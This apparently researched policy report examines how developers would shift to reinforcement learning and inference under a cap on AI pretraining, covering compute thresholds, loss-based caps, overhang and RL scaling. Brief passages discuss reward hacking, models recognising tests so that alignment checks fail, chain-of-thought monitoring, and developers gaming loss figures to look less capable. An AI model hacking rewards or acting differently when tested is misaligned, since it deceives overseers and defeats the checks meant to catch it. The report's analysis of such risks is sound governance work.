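# What developers and states would do if only AI pretraining were capped: the shift to reinforcement learning and inference

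## What a pretraining-only cap would limit and what it would leave free

A pretraining-only cap limits the first stage of building a large AI model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. The cap might apply to the computation a developer uses in that stage or to the result the developer measures at the end of it. It would not restrict later training by trial and reward, known as reinforcement learning, or the running of the finished model.

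Since 2024, developers have relied more heavily on the stages that a pretraining-only cap would leave free, including reinforcement learning and inference. A company that reached the cap would still have its chips, engineers and customers. How companies used these resources would largely determine how much the cap slowed progress and how safe the remaining progress was.

### The three stages

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text and computer code. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but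 it does not dependably follow instructions. The usual measure of its quality is pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Part of it is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. The other large part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum or runs code, or a separate "reward model" trained to judge answers. The developer therefore needs tasks and scorers as well as chips, and much of the chip time goes into generating attempts. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made this stage prominent. RL had taught it to write out a long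 chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before answering.

Inference means running a trained model, which takes a prompt and produces tokens one at a time without changing its parameters. A user can choose to use more computation on a task by requesting a longer chain of thought, by generating many attempts and keeping the best, or by setting the model to work for hours as an agent, using tools with little human direction. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, where a developer runs a model at length to produce training data for the next one. A pretraining-only cap would have trouble dealing with the second use, because its output can be used for pretraining.

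### Counting the work in FLOP

Engineers count all of this in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. For an ordinary dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, two rules of thumb give the totals:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter as a token passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, bringing the total to 6. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers the training formula and a hardware-based alternative, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds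 they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve.

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. That is about three weeks' work for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the rate the Commission assumes in one of its examples.

Suppose the developer then trains the model on a million RL tasks, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 6.4 × 10^11 tokens. Generating each token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6 more. The RL run therefore uses about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the compute used for pretraining.

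A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, a trivial amount. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times more, and 450 million such answers would use as much compute as all of pretraining. A service that handled five million of them a day would use that much in three months. These inference figures are somewhat low because the formula leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to a long preceding text.

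### Why early rules fastened on training compute

When the first rules for advanced AI took shape in 2023 and 2024, training compute had several advantages as a basis for regulation. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that no one can train a model without it, that a developer can estimate it before a run, and that an outsider can verify it afterwards. It also rises with performance. A high threshold spares universities and small firms, because the largest runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware.

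Caputo adds that the pretraining race was easy to monitor because a handful of companies bought enormous numbers of chips, and scaling laws (fitted curves that relate compute and data to loss) let regulators roughly estimate what the next run would yield.

When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks compute trends. It therefore hardly mattered whether a rule counted pretraining alone or all training. The difference has since grown. In an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. That pace cannot have lasted long, because RL would soon have needed more chips than existed, but it lasted long enough that the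 two measures are no longer nearly the same.

Caputo and Ord both wrote in 2025, when reports from the leading companies suggested that larger pretraining runs were producing disappointing results. If so, a pretraining-only cap would forbid something developers were already abandoning. More recent evidence suggests otherwise. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The figures cover only one company and one kind of text, OpenAI's own code, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that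 pretraining has already produced. He proposes a measure of prediction loss as a common yardstick, which developers could also use as the basis for a cap. If he is right, a cap on pretraining would eventually limit progress in the later stages too.

### What existing thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same 10^26 figure.

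None of these thresholds is a cap, because a developer may cross any of them and take on the duties that follow. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using thresholds this way, as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A filter can be rough because the evaluation that follows can correct its mistakes. A cap has no such second step, so any error in what it counts carries over into what it permits.

The laws also count compute used after pretraining. Early in 2025, Caputo worried that the EU threshold would miss reasoning models unless regulators read the Act's word "cumulative" quite broadly. A few months later, the Commission did. Under its guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to changing its parameters. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training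 text written by a model, even if the developer discards some of the samples. The same logic would seem to cover RL attempts. For California, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification.

| Use of compute | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 (revoked) | California SB 53 | Pretraining-only cap |
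|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counted | counted | counted | counted |
| Fine-tuning and RL | counted | counted | counted | free |
| Generating private synthetic data | counted | not counted | not named | depends on drafting |
| Training a reward model | not counted | not counted | not named | free |
| Serving users | not counted | not counted | not counted | free |

The invented model uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, just under the EU threshold of 10^25, and its RL run doesn't push the total over. If the developer doubled the RL compute, the cumulative total would reach 10^25 and the provider's extra duties would begin. The model would still comply with a pretraining-only cap at 10^25, even if the developer multiplied the RL compute by fifty.

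Even the broad EU count leaves out the compute behind a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and failed experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the invented model, one-third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly six times the RL run above. The 10^25 figure dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although dozens of models would soon pass it.

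### The routes a cap leaves open

Regulatory arbitrage means moving activity from what a rule limits to what it leaves free, without breaking the rule. Inspectors might catch a developer that hides a forbidden training run, but one that moves the same chips from pretraining to RL has committed no violation. A government bound by a treaty could likewise keep every promise about pretraining and direct its national computing centres to the stages the treaty does not mention. How much a cap achieves therefore depends on how good the substitutes for pretraining are, and there are three main ones.

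**More reinforcement learning.** The developer keeps the best base model the cap allows and trains it for longer on more tasks. Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models suggests how large the early gains could be. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 at its high setting scored 77%. The additional training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. However, Epoch AI is only guessing that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more inference compute on each question, so some of the gain came from inference, the next route.

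A pretraining-only cap would leave users and developers free to pay for more inference per task, through longer reasoning, more attempts or a bigger team of agents, without changing the model. They could also give the model better tools. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which makes the underlying model far more useful by giving it access to outside tools and data, with no extra training compute.

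**Relabelled or inference-fed training.** A developer could take work that closely resembles pretraining, such as next-token prediction on a huge stock of worked solutions, and label it post-training. Or it could spend uncapped inference compute on producing better data, so that the model learns more from each capped FLOP of pretraining. Microsoft's phi-4 was an early and rather extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data, with help from the stronger GPT-4o, came to about a quarter of its pretraining budget. Relabelling is the easiest of these to forbid on paper, but the rule would need a definition of pretraining that engineers could not evade, and the hardware provides no natural boundary because the same chips run every stage.

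### Two claims about the switch

People who accept that a cap would push effort along these routes can still disagree about whether that is bad.

One argument is that capabilities that depend on heavy inference are easier to monitor and withdraw. A pretrained ability is stored in the model's parameters, so anyone with a copy can use it cheaply, whereas an ability that depends on heavy inference lasts only while someone pays for the chips. Ord considers a hundredfold rise in inference per task. The same chips would then serve 1% as many tasks, so a new model would have a smaller initial effect on the world, and a thief who stole its parameters would still face nearly the whole cost of running it at scale. But Ord also notes that inference relies less on huge single data centres than pretraining does, which would make it harder to find. And someone who wants only a few answers, for instance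 about a chemical weapon, can afford a lot of inference on each.

The opposing claim is that RL and long-running agents carry more risk of misalignment, meaning that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. RL strengthens whatever behavior scores well, which can include reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way its designers did not mean to allow. An agent that works for hours may also do damage before anyone checks its work. If this is right, a cap that spares RL would speed up the riskier part of training while slowing the rest.

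The two claims are compatible because they concern different routes. The first would matter more if developers answered a cap mainly by selling more inference on existing models, and the second would matter more if they put the freed chips into RL or into inference that feeds the next round of training. Ord treats the split between inference at deployment and inference during training as the more important open question about the shift, and a pretraining-only cap would leave that choice to the developers.

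## Capping pretraining by compute or by prediction loss

A pretraining cap could limit how much computation a developer uses, by setting a maximum number of FLOP, or how well its base model predicts text, by setting a minimum loss at which pretraining would have to stop. The choice matters because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same computation.

### A cap on compute

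A FLOP cap has the practical advantages that led legislators to regulate by training compute. But when a developer finds cleaner data or a more efficient training procedure, the same number of FLOP yields a stronger model, so the cap becomes looser even though no one has amended it.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that December, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news item. These include models that advanced the frontier, and some took much less. Few outsiders had expected this. Early in 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell below 10^26 FLOP but that future models would be much bigger, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was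 the first model above 10^26, and extrapolated the trend to around 30 such models.

McCandlish clarified that his figure includes post-training and RL as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Pretraining alone must have used even less compute, so a pretraining-only cap at 10^26 would not have constrained these models.

The statement is qualified by "most", however, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models using more than 10^26 FLOP. He also guessed that the algorithmic improvements of 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. If he is right, a regulator would have to lower a 10^26 FLOP cap to about 3.3 × 10^25 to keep it as strict as it was before those improvements. The regulator would also need to specify the number format, since chips perform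 at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a FLOP count alone doesn't distinguish between them.

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for regulating large developers should fall to 10^25 FLOP. For a cap, a lower number would only postpone the problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his December essay. He reasons that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. A FLOP cap on single pretraining runs would not limit any of those uses, and it would most constrain the developers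 with the least efficient methods.

### A cap on prediction loss

Under a loss cap, better algorithms would let a developer reach the limit sooner and more cheaply, but they would not loosen it.

Prediction loss, also called log-perplexity, is simple to compute. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to the next word, "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and one that gave each 50% would score 0.69.

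OpenAI's published curve covers almost exactly that range. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month scored 0.732. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

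He does not know what those capabilities will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current alignment checks to work less well in that range, as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI's models are close to that range. If their loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to the period after February 2026, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

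Pachocki responds by proposing "common limits". Developers would commit not to cross a given limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He says the limits should rest on "perplexity and other measurements", according to the full passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). A pretraining-only cap is therefore a simplified version of his idea, and he has not asked for it in that form. He also does not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

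Loss is attractive as a yardstick because one number summarises a very broad range of ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test. Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, but loss does not have that problem yet. A developer can also measure it before RL begins. Letting a model reason at length does not lower its perplexity, so the measurement does not depend on how much inference compute the tester has.

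Pachocki names four weaknesses himself, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Comparing loss between companies is difficult.
- A loss figure has no direct connection to the evaluations on which a developer would act. Knowing that a model scored 0.70 does not tell anyone whether it can break into a hospital's network.
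- Loss does not register advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot reach zero, but it is unclear how low it can go.

Prediction losses are hard to compare across companies partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's system splits a passage into 130 tokens and its model averages a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 117. Another company's system splits the same passage into 180 tokens and its model averages 0.65, also for a total of 117. The two models predict the passage equally well, but the second looks far more advanced when judged by loss per token. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would appear to reach a naive common limit on loss per token first.

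The remedy is to divide the total by something that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. Defenders of Pachocki's essay quickly said this would be easy. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. Of the four weaknesses, the omission of post-training looks much harder to fix, because it follows from how the measure is defined.

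### Whether the published curve can be trusted

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve, nearly flat for years and then steep in 2026, is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports Ord's doubt and two possible sources of error. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and the curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

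Ord has also objected that OpenAI tested on computer code. Recent models train on more code than earlier ones did, so a test on code might show a steeper improvement than a test on ordinary prose. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of scores correlated strongly. This makes the objection less worrying in general, but can't settle it for OpenAI's own models, whose training mix is secret.

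Anthropic's figures are probably the best check available. Kaplan published them on 4 December 2026, and 机器之心 gives the values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025. It reached 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. An unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

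Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also see Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than in OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept declining in the years when OpenAI's barely moved. The acceleration is less likely to be purely an artifact, because a second company found a similar pattern on different text. The size of the acceleration remains uncertain, and METR's estimates for OpenAI range from four to ten times the earlier pace, depending on how one fits the trend.

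A further puzzle is that the main capability indices did not start rising faster when OpenAI's loss began to improve faster. This is true of both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's own index. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models may have improved more on loss in some years and more in their use of output tokens in others. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

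In 2024, by contrast, the growth rate of the best ECI score roughly doubled around when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) traces the change to OpenAI, whose loss was nearly flat at the time. A rule based on loss would have detected little change during one of the faster periods of progress on record.

### What loss misses

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not reflect what RL adds. He illustrates this with pairs of figures, and both 机器之心 and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) report those for the OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

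| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Suppose developers had agreed in 2024 not to train a base model with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's test. GPT-4.5, at 0.876, would have broken the agreement. The o3 model, at 0.902, would have complied, although it scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability index. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002, whereas from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 10 points and loss fell by 0.028.

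The example is strong evidence against using loss to rank finished models, but weaker evidence that the cap would achieve nothing. OpenAI did not train GPT-4.5 with the kind of large-scale RL that produced o3. A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5, the better base, would presumably have scored higher than either GPT-4.5 or o3, and a cap at 0.89 would have prevented OpenAI from building it. Some of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 also came from extra inference compute.

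Anthropic's 2026 models show the same inversion on a smaller scale. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and an index score of 175.8. Opus 5.5, released in September, had a worse loss of 0.243 but a better score of 177.4. A cap at a loss of 0.24 would have blocked the August model and allowed the higher-scoring Opus 5.5. The gap between the two models is small enough that differences in testing might explain it, and over the rest of the year the two measures mostly improved together. For example, an unreleased November model had a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's and scored 6.9 points higher on the index.

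Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss cap. He fitted a linear formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as progress overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

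Ivanov infers from this that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. Under a cap, companies would move money and researchers into the unrestricted stages, which could push the figure above 52%. The figure might also be too high for a world with a cap, because developers of open-weight models may train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of the improvement at a fixed loss may have come from better pretraining elsewhere. The estimate is a reasonable starting point for thinking that a loss cap would slow progress substantially without stopping it.

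The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could game the measure. Customers do not buy pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing if its base model looks worse on the official test than it really is. Making a finished model look worse on a broad capability index would hurt the company more, because it would have to either weaken its product or lie about the results. Developers may not even need to cheat deliberately, because many of their technical choices affect measured loss but have little effect on the final product. A binding limit would give them a reason to prefer the choices that raise the loss.

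In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity with only trivial harm to its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could do this on purpose, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues would rely on technical auditors, who could read the training code and data and run a short extra training pass to bring out abilities a company had hidden. They concede that the line between gaming the measure and ordinary engineering may be unclear, since a company can have honest reasons for a change that also raises its measured loss.

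The third drawback is that a pretraining cap would, Kaplan expects, lead companies to apply much heavier RL to smaller, cheaper base models, which he considers riskier than letting pretraining improve. He also thinks they might slip ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after training ends.

### Overhang, and the case for capping anyway

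Larsen and colleagues examine a deliberately simple rule, under which developers would train no model with a lower perplexity than today's for at least the next few months. Their main additional worry is overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods during the cap, and companies would have a strong incentive to fund that work. A company that broke the cap, or waited until it ended, could apply the accumulated discoveries all at once and return to something near the original trend. A spy or a leak could also deliver them to a rival outside the agreement.

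If research under a six-month cap continued to produce improvements at OpenAI's 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, the stored gain would be roughly 0.08, or about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The actual gain would probably be lower, because part of that pace came from larger training runs and some methods can be shown to work only at full scale.

OpenAI's recent history may offer a similar real case, although no cap caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research, and drew on compute it had not been able to use well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described that month's model, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By November, OpenAI's loss was about 0.15 below GPT-4's, after hardly moving for years.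 gw does not claim to be certain of this account, but it fits the timing and suggests that a delay in pretraining can end in a rapid catch-up.

A FLOP cap also creates overhang. Companies can use new algorithms immediately, but they will have the chips for larger runs when the cap ends. Larsen and colleagues note that moving compute away from capability research, or delaying the deployment of finished models, would also build up unused capacity. A pretraining-only cap creates somewhat less overhang than a limit on general capability because companies can keep turning post-training advances into better models, though that freedom also weakens the cap.

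That freedom leads to their other serious concern, that today's base models are plausibly already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could most likely build still more capable AI despite the perplexity cap. They do not claim to know how much further post-training can go without better pretraining, but they conclude that any lasting slowdown would need limits on more than perplexity.

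They would still adopt the cap, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. Their main argument is that a cap would delay some advances, and that an overhang makes the delay harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra months did good. If governments or companies lifted the limit gradually, or never lifted it, there might be no sudden burst of progress. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and amend the rule. They regard the omission of RL as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one, unless the cap distracted from something better. They think a working standard would more likely lead to wider limits than prevent them.

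The argument that a cap would gain time depends on what people do with the extra months. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doubts that anyone soon will. This objection applies more to Pachocki's version than to a fixed pause, because his limits would hold until monitoring reached a milestone that developers have yet to define. Larsen and colleagues would strengthen the cap by also restricting research on pretraining algorithms. That would address the cause of the overhang, but inspectors would have to oversee research as well as training runs.

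Anthropic has already tried a small, voluntary restriction on pretraining. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and shift effort to alignment research and protecting its models' parameters from theft, 机器之心 reported.

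## How far reinforcement learning can replace pretraining

If RL could provide all the gains of larger pretraining runs, a cap on pretraining alone would change how companies train their models but wouldn't slow them down much. The evidence suggests that RL substitutes very well for pretraining in small amounts, but less well as developers use more of it. Researchers disagree about how quickly the returns to RL fall and whether it teaches a model anything new.

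### One step of training

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical setup. Each training step starts with 48 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and the program scores them.

The training procedure then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus this average, which is 0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The slightly changed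 model then starts on the next batch.

If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The developer therefore needs a constant supply of tasks that the model can solve only some of the time. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the coding model that the programming-tool company Cursor was training began to get most of its training problems right, so the company had to find and create harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests score the result.

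Good tasks are also expensive. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the tasks and simulated workplaces used to train models.

Generating attempts often takes most of the chip time in RL, although it requires only about a third as much arithmetic as training on them. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. If the chips run at less than a third of their training speed during generation, generation takes more than half of the total time. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. Developers also spend chip time generating attempts at problems that turn out to be too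 easy or too hard, and these attempts don't improve the model.

### What a long attempt teaches

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text by comparing its prediction with the token that came next. Ord puts this at about 3 bits of new information per token for most of the run. In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the model learns at most 1 bit from a whole attempt. It learns the full bit only on tasks it solves half the time, and about 0.47 bits on tasks it solves a tenth of the time.

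A reinforcement learning attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 1 bit, while pretraining on as many tokens would supply about 30,000 bits. For a million-token agent task, the ratio is about three million to one.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Developers can also give more detailed feedback than whether the attempt succeeded. An attempt by Cursor's model might run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the model called a tool that did not exist, the company corrected the mistake at that point by inserting a hint listing the available tools and training the model toward what it would have done with the hint.

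Ord suspects that the main drawback of RL's low information rate will be a loss of breadth. Larger pretraining runs improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted, while RL mostly improves the skills a developer selects. If so, progress under a cap would be narrower. That would do little to reassure people worried about AI speeding up its own development, since programming is one of the first skills companies select.

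### Ord's exchange rates

In his late 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tries to estimate how much inference or pretraining compute a given amount of RL compute is worth. He relies mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on the mathematics competition AIME. In one, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, but the RL line has half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

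OpenAI's later charts fit this pattern. Across the training of o1 and o3, RL compute grew 10,000-fold and the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%. o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on programming and science tests. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord is assuming that increase.

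Ord compares RL with pretraining using two outside estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching one of those jumps would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord calls this ratio an educated guess, and it is the weakest of his ratios because it combines several rough estimates, one of which comes from research on board games.

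He also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model that Anthropic probably built it from. With answers of the same length, the reasoning model did somewhat better. But RL had taught it to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and the extra tokens produced a much larger gain. A company pays for RL once, but it or its customers must pay for the longer reasoning every time they use the model.

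### The replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve with enough effort. But RL both lowers the cost of those tasks and makes it possible to complete others that the earlier model could not complete with any amount of inference, including many of the long programming tasks METR uses. Ord's exchange rates leave out this second effect, because he can compare two models' costs only at scores that both can reach.

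Commenters on Ord's essay argued that some skills can come only from RL. Very little text on the internet records someone recovering from a failed command three hours into a programming job, so a larger pretraining run might not teach that skill at all. In that case, no amount of extra pretraining compute could substitute for the RL compute needed to teach it. Ord would accept part of this, since he agrees that RL makes long reasoning productive.

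Epoch AI also considers the data limited. Ord reads his slopes from a handful of points on charts, and the slope can depend heavily on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their own recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, GRPO, although the experiments were much smaller in scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a small part of the total cost, and its methods have probably improved since.

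The low information rate does not explain the shallow slope by itself. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute at every level of performance, its line would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. Longer attempts could flatten the line. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. Developers who found a way to keep attempts short might therefore get better returns than Ord expects.

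### Early and late returns

In its essay with Google DeepMind's policy staff, Epoch AI reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that RL gives much more capability per FLOP than further pretraining. When OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1, the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50% to 95%. Using the same small amount of compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the score. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on AIME over 8,000 RL steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, while Khatri and colleagues estimate only 3.75%, based on GPU-hours.

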